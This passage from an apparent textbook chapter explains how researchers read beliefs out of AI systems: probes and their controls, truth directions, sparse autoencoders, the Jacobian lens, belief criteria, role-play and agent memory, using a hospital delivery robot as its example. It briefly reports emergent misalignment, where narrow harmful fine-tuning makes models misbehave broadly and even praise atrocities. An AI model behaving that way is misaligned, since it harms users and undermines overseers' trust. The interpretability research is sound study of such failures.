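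The fifth step may not expose a faulty probe. Subtracting (2, 0) from (1.6, 0.4) gives (−0.4, 0.4), which lowers the network's readings of both the lock and the light. If the robot then stops, it may be because the network now represents the corridor as dark.

### Controls for probes

A flexible enough probe can succeed by memorising. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. For the robot, the inspector would toss a coin for each door, label every photograph of that door with the result, and train a second probe to predict the label. The coin tosses are unrelated to anything the robot knows, so the second probe can do well only by recognising each door and memorising its label. A score of 95% on locks is weak evidence if the same kind of probe scores 93% on coin tosses, and better evidence if it scores 55%. Hewitt and Liang tested this on grammatical categories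 and found that small neural-network probes learned the arbitrary labels nearly as well as the real ones, while linear probes did much worse on the arbitrary labels. This is one reason researchers often prefer linear probes, even though these can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form.

Another control replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. They trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about animals. They measured each probe's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All four probes reached 1.0 on the trained model but only 0.50 to 0.58 on the randomised one. The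 probes were therefore detecting something the model had learned in training. The control can't establish that this was truth, since training also teaches a model which words tend to occur together.

Neither control shows that the network uses the information. Suppose the robot's camera network carries a trace of the wall colour through every layer only because no step in training removed it. A probe will find the colour easily and pass both controls, but this won't help the inspector explain why the robot turned left. The trace isn't a belief, because the network doesn't use it.

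### Reading and altering a game board

The classic demonstration that researchers can find and change such a representation comes from the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opposing discs they trap. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. It still learned to predict legal moves with very few mistakes.

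Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about a fifth of the time. Small neural networks used as probes were wrong less than 2% of the time, but did far worse on a network with random weights. To test whether Othello-GPT used this internal board, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe read a different disc on one square. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. On average, about 0.1 predictions per board were wrong for the new position, compared with about 2.7 when the researchers left the activations alone. This worked even for positions that no legal game could produce, which the network can't have memorised.

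The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. In 2023 Neel Nanda showed that linear probes worked very well when trained to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network didn't need to represent discs by colour, and a linear probe for colour would have had to reverse its answer every turn. An inspector who stopped at the first result might have concluded that the network didn't represent the board in any simple form.

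The work was also easier in Othello than it would be in a hospital. The rules determine the contents of every square after every move, so Li and colleagues had unlimited correct labels and knew exactly which behaviour should follow from each change.

### The search for a truth direction

An inspector can use a probe for locks to answer only one question. A more useful probe would take any sentence, such as "Ward 5 is reachable", and detect whether the model treats it as true, which would be close to running a query. Several groups have looked for a single "truth direction" in language models' activations that separates true statements from false ones on every topic.

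One obvious test of a probe is whether it still works on negated statements. Using eight Llama models, Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with the two smallest models and succeeded on four with the 13-billion-weight and 8-billion-weight models. They succeeded on all six only with the chat version of the largest model, which has 70 billion weights. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that earlier failures were due to the models, not the probes. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a lenient criterion.

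A newer study suggests that part of the explanation is where in the model they looked. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a separate probe at every layer. Their main model was the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated sentences was close to zero, so it got nearly all of them backwards. The problem disappeared by the middle layers.

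A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activation is roughly

h = average + t·g + t·p·q

where g is a direction that follows truth and q is one that reverses its meaning when the sentence contains "not". On affirmative sentences p is always 1, so the probe can't tell the two apart and learns g + q. Applied to a negated sentence, it gives

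t (g − q) · (g + q) = t (|g|² − |q|²)

If q is longer than g, the score has the wrong sign. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7 the reversing direction explained about 0.38 of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, so in this simple model a probe trained on affirmative sentences would do no better than chance. Bao and colleagues had used layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 for its chat version, so their mixed results for these models may partly reflect the choice of layer. This doesn't explain the failures of the smallest models, which Poulis and colleagues didn't test.

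Bao and colleagues found that probes worked better under other transformations. Probes trained on single statements also worked on pairs joined by "and" or "or", though results for "or" were weaker on three topics. They also worked on exam questions and trivia, and mistakes in the prompt's worked examples hardly affected the probes.

Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions correctly 55.3% of the time. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that about four-fifths of the rejected answers were wrong, but that the probe rejected only about 35% of all the wrong answers. A hospital could use such a filter to decide which of a robot's claims to check first, but couldn't assume that the accepted claims were true.

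Beliefs about statements that take intermediate steps to check are even harder to read out. Poulis and colleagues built nine sets of statements. Some required only recall, sometimes with a "not" or an "and". Others required counting items in a list of five, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", or were sums with one, two or three operations. True and false recall statements formed separate clusters by the early or middle layers, but for sums and longer counts, a direction that could be used to tell true from false appeared only in later layers, if at all.

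Training on a harder task didn't solve the problem. A probe trained on counts over two cities scored 0.57 on counts over five, while a probe trained directly on five scored 0.82. The model can handle two cities without counting, by checking whether both are in the country. Performance began to fall at three cities. In arithmetic, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three operations.

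The wording of the prompt mattered too. When Poulis and colleagues put the instruction "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the best direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the direction found without it. The instruction also made some probes transfer better. A probe trained on two-operation sums transferred only weakly to simple facts without an instruction, but averaged 0.96 with one. An inspector therefore can't fit a probe while questioning the robot and assume it will still work while the robot goes about its rounds.

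These results matter for the nurse's question because the robot has to derive "Ward 5 is reachable" from other facts, and truth directions are least reliable when the model has to compute and hold intermediate results. The symbolic reasoner is strong in this case because its proof tree lists the intermediate results.

Some probes may have failed because the model had no correct belief to find. Poulis and colleagues didn't examine the models' answers, so they can't rule this out for the hardest sums. They also note that harder tasks had longer statements, that they read only the last token, and that their models had at most 9 billion weights. Bao and colleagues didn't test whether the models use the "truth direction", and they suspect that probes partly detect what people widely accept rather than what is true. The name may be a wishful mnemonic of the kind McDermott complained about.

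### Finding patterns without labels

A probe finds only what the inspector thought to ask about. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for recurring patterns in activations without labels. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from as few of them as it can. If dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ ≥ 0 is how strongly it is active, training tries to minimise

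|h − Σ fᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance between them.

Suppose that an autoencoder trained on the robot's layer finds the directions (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). It can then write

(1.6, 0.4) = 0.6 × (1, −1) + 1.0 × (1, 1)
(1.6, 2.8) = 0.6 × (−1, 1) + 2.2 × (1, 1)

It has separated the lock from the light without labels for either. An inspector must still work out what each feature means, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. If the inputs that most strongly activate (1, −1) all show unlocked doors with a green sign, "unlocked" and "green sign" are equally good names for that feature.

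*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) lists the cost of training and this extra step of interpretation as the method's main drawbacks. Other researchers have found more serious ones. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues showed that a feature that seems to mean "this word begins with S" can fail to activate on particular words that begin with S, because a more specific feature activates instead. An inspector relying on a "door locked" feature could miss a locked door in the same way. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues reported that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights produced features that scored about as well as those from trained models on automated measures of interpretability. A readable feature is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the corresponding concept. In the same year, researchers at Google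 DeepMind found that probes built on these features were worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and gave the method a lower priority.

Despite such results, the features can still help with exploration. An inspector who doesn't know what to look for can use them to form a hypothesis, then test it with both a probe trained on labelled data and an intervention.

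### Putting activations into words

Some methods translate an activation directly into words. The simplest is the logit lens. A language model's final step turns its last vector into a score for every token, and the logit lens applies that same step to a vector from an earlier layer to produce a ranked list of tokens. It works well in layers near the end of the model and worse in earlier ones, where the same numbers may mean something else.

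Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens to correct for this. They make a tiny change to an activation and calculate how it would affect the model's final vectors, both at the current position in the text and at later ones. Averaging this over 1,000 texts gives a table J for each layer:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h
word scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn a final vector into token scores, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are those that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts, so the model may not be about to output them in this one.

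Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from 2025. When the model read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, a word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To check whether the model was using it, they replaced only the activation's "spider" component with an "ant" component, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, this kind of replacement produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

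To rule out the possibility that the "spider" direction simply contained some of the answer "8", Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate step with swapping the answer itself. Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then determines how many legs it has.

They also used the lens to analyze ordinary probes. For 90 such questions, they built a difference-of-means probe for the intermediate step and split its direction into a part made of a few lens words and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they prevented the concept from re-entering through the lens words. So a probe can find a real representation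 even though most of its direction has little to do with how the model reaches its answer.

An inspector can't tell from the lens alone which words the model's output depends on. In an experiment with eight short passages, "Spanish" appeared in the lens when the model read a passage in Spanish, whatever the task. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer when the task was to name the language or an author who wrote in it (from García Márquez to Victor Hugo). But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

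The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When asked to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, the model broke its lines at about the right place, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. No numbers appeared in the lens during this task, though they did when the researchers asked for the count. An inspector who read only the lens while the model was writing would have wrongly concluded that it wasn't keeping track of line length.

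Gurnee and colleagues describe further limits of the lens. It has one direction per token, so it has no single entry for a concept that takes several tokens to name. Its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise, and the researchers could not make sense of some lists from later layers. Exchanges involving number words often failed. They recommend the lens for flagging suspicious behaviour but do not claim that it would reveal every sophisticated plan, because a well-practised behaviour might bypass the words.

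The most awkward limitation for the delivery robot is that the output is a list. If it contains "door", "three", "four", "locked" and "open", the inspector can't tell which door is locked. Translating vectors back into symbols includes recovering who or what fills each role.

More expressive methods produce whole sentences. One inserts the activation into a prompt and has the model itself describe it. Another trains a separate model to answer questions about activations. A third, the natural-language autoencoder, trains a model to describe an activation so that another model can rebuild the activation from the text. According to Gurnee and colleagues, these methods can express relations that their lens cannot, but they require much more computation and carry a greater risk of confabulation, meaning descriptions with no basis in the activation.

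A method of this kind might report, "The robot thinks door 3 is locked because the porter locked it for the night." The claim that the door is locked may come from the activation, while the explanation about the porter may come from what the describing model has learned about hospitals. The sentence resembles a proof tree with a source attached, but the inspector has to test each claim separately, for instance by comparing it with a labelled probe or changing the activation and observing what the robot does.

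## Testing whether a readout is what the agent acts on

At 07:15, the delivery robot plans its routes and saves them. At 09:00, a porter locks door 3 and a nurse corrects the fact base. A query to the fact base now correctly returns that door 3 is locked. The robot still drives to door 3, because it follows the saved routes and never checks the fact base again. The corrected entry is easy to read, but it isn't one of the robot's beliefs, because nothing the robot does depends on it.

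A probe can mislead an inspector in the same way if it finds information the network never uses, such as the wall colour. In either case, the inspector needs to test a reading by something other than its clarity.

### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that an internal state of a language model should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote the conditions for neural networks, but an inspector can also apply them to a database.

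Accuracy means that the readings are mostly true on questions the agent should be able to get right. The inspector tests the robot's fact base by printing it out and trying the 40 doors the robot passed this morning, and tests a probe by running it on the robot's camera images of the same doors. Either one fails if it matches the locks about as often as a coin toss would. A single mismatch doesn't count as failure, since the robot can believe that door 3 is unlocked after someone has locked it. Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help explain why the agent succeeds at its work.

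A readout's accuracy is weak evidence by itself because many other properties, such as being "true and easy to check online", coincide with truth on any set of questions whose answers are settled. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to the test data for an earlier group's probes, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

Readings are coherent if they stay the same when a sentence is rephrased and are consistent across sentences built with "and", "or" and "not". The fact base fails if it lists door 3 as both locked and unlocked. A probe fails if it gives "Door 3 is locked" a probability of 0.8 and "Door 3 is not locked" 0.7, since the two should add up to 1. The inspector doesn't need to know the state of the lock, which makes the test easy to run but also lets a readout pass without being informative. An empty fact base, for example, never contradicts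 itself. *JevBench* (2026), a coherence test for models that output probabilities, includes a reference model that gives every option the same probability whatever the input. It scores 89.4 for coherence, although its answers are no better than chance.

Uniformity means that one method of reading works across subjects. Suppose one contractor recorded locked doors in the east wing as "lockState, locked" and another recorded those in the west wing as "status, 2". An inspector who searches for the first expression will miss the locked doors in the west wing. The equivalent test for a probe is to fit it on doors and try it on lifts. The probe fails if the direction it uses has the opposite sign for lifts. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity matters more to the inspector than to the agent. An agent might keep track of the truth in different ways for different subjects, and a better theory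 of where to look could make its beliefs readable, much as a table of the contractors' codes would let the inspector find the locked doors in both wings.

Use means that the agent relies on the state, as one relies on a belief, to determine what it does. On a copy of the robot's software, the inspector changes door 3 from locked to unlocked and asks for a route, then changes it back and asks again. If the robot relies on saved routes, it gives the same answer both times, so the fact base fails this test. For a network, the inspector changes the activation instead. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising a customer who wants to save money and has found two similar record players, priced at $50 and $75. The inspector pushes the model's activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the $75 player "because it is cheaper", it was using the altered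 state. This reason shows that the model is still trying to save the customer money and is wrong only about which price is lower.

Use is the hardest condition to test because behaviour also depends on goals. If a robot believes a door is locked, it should turn away when making a delivery but drive up to the door when sent to check the locks. The inspector therefore has to fix the goal and write down the expected change in behaviour before altering the state. A state can pass this test without being a belief. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four conditions to emotion-like states in language models and finds the best evidence for use, while accuracy has no direct equivalent because an emotion isn't true or false.

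### Predicting an agent's answers from one number

If an agent has a degree of belief, it should show up in many of the agent's answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this without looking inside the models, by asking whether an observer can infer a single number from some of a model's answers and use it to predict the others.

They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. For each case, they asked for three reports of likelihood and 13 decisions. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. For the robot, one such set would be:

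- Go to door 3 if the probability that it is unlocked is at least 20%.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if door 3 is unlocked and loses 1 if it isn't.
- Decide whether to go, given that missing an open door costs four times as much as a wasted trip.

An agent that maximises its expected score should say yes to all three if its degree of belief is above 0.2. In general, a bet that gains r points or loses 1 is worth taking if the agent's degree of belief is above 1/(r + 1).

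Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which every answer to a case depends on one hidden number z between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision j,

log-odds(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds(z), with βⱼ > 0

where the log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The requirement that β be positive means that a higher degree of belief can only make "yes" more likely. Without some such restriction, one number could encode any behaviour at all and the exercise would prove nothing. The switch from mostly "no" to mostly "yes" comes where log-odds(z) = −α/β. With β = 5 and α = 6.93, for instance, it comes at z = 0.2. The agent then says yes 94% of the time when z is 0.3 and 2% of the time when z is 0.1.

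On cases held out from the fitting, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the three reports and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (chance is 50%) and explained 60 to 90% of the variance. Weaker models scored much lower. For the strongest models, the predictions still explained about 60 to 80% of the variance when the statistical model was fitted without data from the framing or domain being tested. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, so an inspector may need to ask only for a probability.

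Some of the weaker models were inconsistent in an orderly way. They often demanded a higher probability before accepting a bet than before following an equivalent rule. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model can still have a degree of belief, one that it doesn't reliably convert into the numbers it states. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they examined for this, the effect was largely absent. (They dropped cases with malformed answers, which cost Llama 3.1 70B 37% of its Werewolf games, so the models weren't compared on identical cases.)

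Another experiment tested whether z is a belief of the model or of a single run. Two models wrote five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then gave five probabilities after each passage. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case came from differences between the passages. A model's belief about a patient may therefore differ between runs, so an inspector has to specify the run as well as the weights.

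None of this locates a belief inside the network. Every prompt contained the whole case, so a model could work out each of its 16 answers from scratch, using the patient's age and medical history, and the answers would agree because the patient was the same. One number would then summarise the answers even though no single internal state produced them. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief requires a particular kind of internal state. An intervention could help test for a shared state, because if one state carries the belief, altering it should shift all 16 answers together.

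### When a model plays a part

A second problem for behavioural tests is that a language model can answer consistently while playing someone else. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would probably have accepted. One of Darwin's was that an invisible aether transmits light waves. They compared these with other false statements, on the same topics, that the character would have rejected.

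They induced the characters most lightly with a prompt, and more strongly by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further to adjust its weights, on 300 answers in character. The most thorough method, Open Character Training, starts from a written description of a character's voice and outlook, trains the model to prefer answers that fit the description, and then trains the model on descriptions of itself as the character. For comparison, they also tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

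They measured belief in two ways. A truth probe, calibrated so that ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, gave each statement a score. In the behavioural tests, the researchers put a false claim into the model's previous answer and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depend on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

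| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned models answered questions about their name, birthplace and occupation in character 98% of the time. However, they usually gave up the character's false beliefs after one sceptical question, often without leaving the role. An inspector who relied on such a model's assertions would have credited it with beliefs that it neither defended nor used in its reasoning.

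The other two rows are harder to interpret. Models from Open Character Training defended their claims slightly more often than the misaligned models did, but their probe scores rose less than half as much. Some of this difference may come from the subject matter. The characters' errors concerned the knowledge of their time, while the misaligned models' probe scores rose most for denials of historical atrocities and praise of the people responsible.

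The probe may also be measuring plausibility. After fine-tuning, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43, nearly halfway to "true", but the training had raised them by only 0.05, so most of that score was present before any role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes might track how likely or coherent a statement is. They do find some agreement between probe scores and which statements the fine-tuned model defends. It defended about 7% of statements one standard deviation below the average probe score and about 27% of those one standard deviation above it. This correlation is weak (0.21), and it can't establish that the model uses the state the probe measures.

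Emergent misalignment rotated the truth direction in Llama by more than 50 degrees, so the researchers trained a new probe for each retrained model. An inspector who updates a robot's network and keeps the old probe may be reading along the wrong direction.

### Stored memory and the memory that guides action

*Operative Contexts*, a paper for ICML 2026, draws the same distinction for agents that keep notes. It separates stored memory from operative context, which is the information that actually guides the agent's behaviour. It uses the term "silent contextual misalignment" for failures in which outdated, uncertain or wrongly scoped information guides an action and the user can't see this.

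The paper proposes four kinds of stress test. For the delivery robot, they might look like this:

- **Conflict revision:** The notes contain "door 3 unlocked, 07:10" and "door 3 locked, 09:00". The robot should act on the later one or report the conflict.
- **Scope control:** A note permits the robot to use the staff lift during a fire drill. It should not use the lift on an ordinary day.
- **Task-demand selection:** The robot has notes about both locks and patients' meals. Only the notes about locks should affect its choice of door.
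- **Uncertainty preservation:** A porter wrote that door 4 is "probably" open. The robot should not plan as if he had checked.

Finding the right memory is not enough to pass the first test. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests how memories distort an agent's judgement, describes cases where an outdated memory still affects the answer even though the agent recognises the newer one. If an inspector asked such an agent which memory was current and relied on its correct answer, they would wrongly predict what it will do.

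In *MemoSync* (2026), a study of software developers and their AI agents, 12 participants wanted to view and edit the memory that the agent was actually using. The agent selected memories on each turn without showing which ones, so participants could catch a wrong memory while the agent was working only if the agent mentioned it in a reply. A log of retrieved notes would help, but it would record only which notes the program gave the language model, and the model may have ignored them.

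The more direct test is to delete a note from a copy of the agent and run the task again. If the robot's route changes, the note mattered. Otherwise, the robot may have ignored the note or may hold the same information elsewhere. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that an agent's beliefs may be spread over explicit memory, retrieved text, accumulated summaries and the network's weights. Deleting "door 3 unlocked, 07:10" achieves little if yesterday's summary contains "reach ward 5 through door 3", so the inspector has to remove both.

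A builder can also limit how much stored memory can drive action on its own. *ContextFlow* (2026), a design for agents that carry out long physical tasks, lets a remembered cue guide action only when live evidence and the requirements of the current stage support it. A robot built this way would look at the lock before acting on the 07:10 note. An inspector could then check both the note and the observation that confirmed it.

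### Whether "belief" is the right word

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, defends the most ambitious programme for reading beliefs. He wants to explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. The long-term goal is a thought log, a running list of these attitudes. For the robot, part of it might be:

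- Goal: I reach ward 5.
- Belief (0.9): Door 3 is unlocked.
- Goal: I go to door 3.

His best argument is that a list of active concepts leaves out what matters most for safety. The concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system representing "kill humans" and in one representing "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition isn't enough, because a robot that believes door 3 is locked will turn back, while a robot that has "door 3 is locked" as a goal will go and lock it.

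Existing methods fall far short of producing a thought log. A standard probe must be trained for each proposition, and sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts rather than propositions. Chalmers sees some promise in work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues, who recovered propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy) by detecting which name a network had linked to which country. But he knows of no established way to read goals, and he expects the programme to take decades.

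There may also be no single correct log to recover. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) revives an argument from the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires can fit an agent equally well. If the robot turns back at door 3, it may want to enter and believe the door is locked, or want to stay out and believe the door is unlocked. Chalmers can partly reply that his interpreter may use the network's weights and activations as well as its behaviour. If altering the lock representation makes the robot go in, the first interpretation gains support. It is unknown whether such evidence would always rule out all but one interpretation.

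Davidson and Daniel Dennett thought that an agent has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. One argument for this view is that people attributed beliefs to one another successfully for thousands of years without seeing inside anyone's head. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the same approach works for capable language models. Role-play is a difficult case for the view but doesn't refute it, because the sceptical question that exposed the actors was itself a test of behaviour.

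Herrmann and Levinstein reply that behaviour is weaker evidence of belief in language models than in people, but that models' internals are easier to study. An economist can discover what someone believes by offering money for correct forecasts, but a language model can't be paid and may not want anything. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number inside it. The point about behaviour has lost some force now that language models run agents that act over many steps and leave much more behaviour to interpret. The point about internals still holds, and an inspector with access to the activations has no reason to ignore them.

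Other philosophers think talk of belief doesn't fit these systems at all. Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what training rewards with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and they came to track the truth in some domains because it helped them reproduce. A language model might likewise track the truth because it helps with prediction. This argument allows that a model could have beliefs but doesn't show that any model does. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that calling a model a believer would not be very useful if none of its internal states met the four conditions.

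Patricia and Paul Churchland raised the more general doubt that belief and desire are crude categories from everyday psychology, which a mature science might replace. Chalmers concedes that the categories may need refining but thinks that any useful explanation will need something like goals and models of the world. Someone with a complete account of a robot's arithmetic could predict its every movement without understanding the reason for any of them. Chalmers is willing to use a broad notion of belief that requires no mind and covers even a thermostat. This avoids the dispute about minds, but calling a state a belief in this sense tells an inspector very little. The inspector still has to find out which behaviour depends on the state and how reliably.

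### Checking the claim "the agent believes p"

Someone who can answer only a few of the questions below should make a weaker claim, such as "the database contains p", "a probe reads p" or "the agent answers as if p".

1. Which agent is the claim about? Give the version of the weights, the contents of memory, the run and the time.
2. Has this way of reading been right on other questions that the agent should be able to answer, including negated ones?
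3. What does the same method give for the denial of p, for a paraphrase and for an obvious consequence?
4. Does the method work on subjects, and in situations, other than those used to develop it?
5. If someone changes the state while the goal stays fixed, does behaviour change as predicted in advance? Does it stay the same after an equally large change to an unrelated state?
6. Could a summary, a saved plan or the weights hold another copy of p?
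7. Does the agent keep to p when someone questions it, and does it use p in a task that doesn't mention p?
8. Would the evidence look the same if p were a goal, a part the agent was playing or merely a plausible sentence?

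## Translating between symbols and vectors

A hospital with a knowledge graph may want a neural network to use it, for instance to guess which connections are missing from the graph. An inspector who has only a network may want to translate its vectors into facts and try to prove something about them. In both directions, it is fairly easy to preserve which facts are present and which things are alike, but much harder to preserve what follows from the facts.

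### Relations as shifts

In 2013 Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, proposed TransE, the embedding method that turns each relation into a shift from one point to another. For a triple with subject h, relation r and object t, its score is a distance:

f(h, r, t) = |h + r − t|

The smaller the distance, the more plausible the triple. In training, a program takes a true triple, swaps its subject or object for another entity, and adjusts the vectors until the true triple's distance is smaller by some margin γ:

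loss = max(0, f(true) + γ − f(altered))

If "door3, connects, ward5" has a distance of 0.2, "door3, connects, lift2" has a distance of 0.5 and γ is 1, the loss is 0.7, and training will push the two distances further apart. This happens even if door 3 does lead to lift 2 and the graph doesn't list it.

Some patterns of inference carry over well to vectors. If one shift leads from a door to its corridor and another from the corridor to its building, their sum leads from the door to its building. The survey *Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2022) lists four patterns that a good method should capture and finds that TransE can capture three: composition (as in the door example), inversion ("opens" and "is opened by") and antisymmetry (if A is B's father, B isn't A's).

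The pattern it misses is symmetry. If ward 5 is next to ward 6, then ward 6 is next to ward 5, so the embedding needs

ward5 + nextTo = ward6
ward6 + nextTo = ward5

Adding these equations and cancelling the wards leaves 2 × nextTo = 0, so the shift is zero and the two wards have the same vector. *RotatE* (2019) makes this objection to TransE and replaces the shift with a rotation. A half-turn applied twice returns every point to its start, so it can represent "next to". But a half-turn takes ward 5 to only one point, so if ward 5 is next to both ward 6 and ward 7, those two must have the same vector.

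The proof against TransE assumes that the equations hold exactly. In *Toward Understanding The Effect Of Loss function On Then Performance Of Knowledge Graph Embedding*, Nayyeri, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out that a training method can accept a triple whenever its distance is below some limit, and that symmetry becomes possible once the limit exceeds the length of r. For example, if ward 5 is at (0, 0), ward 6 is at (0, 1) and nextTo is (1, 0), the distance is √2, about 1.41, in both directions, so a limit of 1.5 accepts both triples.

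However, the distance from a ward to itself is the length of the shift, which is 1, so the same limit also accepts the claim that every ward is next to itself. This is unavoidable if all triples have the same limit. The shift r is the average of h + r − t and t + r − h, so it can't be longer than both of them, and a limit that accepts a triple and its reverse must also accept the self-pairs. This mistake is probably harmless for a route planner, but the claim is neither in the graph nor implied by it.

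### Building logic into boxes

Other methods use shapes whose geometry mirrors logical relations. They start from an ontology, a set of general statements about types and relations, such as "every fire door is a door". They assign each type a box, and the statement holds if the fire-door box lies inside the door box. Containment is transitive, like the "every X is a Y" relation, so if the door box lies inside the fixture box, the fire-door box does too, with no further training.

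EL++ is a restricted logical language for writing ontologies. *Dual Box Embeddings for the Description Logic EL++* (2023) describes an embedding method that gives each relation two boxes, one for its subjects and one for its objects. The paper proves that if the training loss reaches zero, the boxes are a model of the ontology, meaning an interpretation in which all its statements are true. *TransBox* (2024) proves a similar result for another method if the loss is zero for every statement. The survey *Ontology Embedding* (2024) notes that many methods have such a proof and that researchers sometimes call the property soundness.

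The name is misleading, because this isn't the kind of soundness that the robot's rule-based reasoning has. Suppose an ontology states only that every isolation room is a room and every room on ward 5 is a room. With boxes that have just one dimension, training might produce

- Room = [0, 10]
- IsolationRoom = [1, 5]
- Ward5Room = [2, 4]

The loss is zero and both statements hold. But the ward 5 box also lies inside the isolation box, so every room on ward 5 is an isolation room here. If training had put Ward5Room at [6, 8], the loss would also have been zero, but no room on the ward would have been an isolation room. Entailment requires a statement to be true in every interpretation that satisfies the premises, and an embedding provides only one. A zero-loss embedding in which a statement is false therefore proves that the statement doesn't follow from the premises, but no single embedding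 can prove that a statement does follow.

Even this guarantee fails if the loss is small but not zero, and *Dual Box Embeddings for the Description Logic EL++* notes that training may not reach zero. If each box in a chain of ten sticks out of the next by up to 0.1, the first may stick out of the last by up to 0.9. A long inference might then be badly wrong even where short ones are nearly right, and the boxes would not show where the error began.

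### Learned vectors and learned rules

A builder who wants to predict missing facts can also have a program learn explicit rules from the graph. AnyBURL is one such program. It might find that doors to a ward are usually unlocked during visiting hours, and write

unlocked(D) if connects(D, W) and visitingNow(W)

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) compares embeddings with learned rules as part of a wider study of systems that combine neural and symbolic methods. It compares systems by their reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning, which form the acronym RAIL. Embeddings reason implicitly, through distances between vectors, while rule learners apply their rules step by step. People can be expected to read the rules, the graph and the new facts, but embeddings are hard to interpret. Both learn from the graph, though rule learners also apply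 what they learn back to it.

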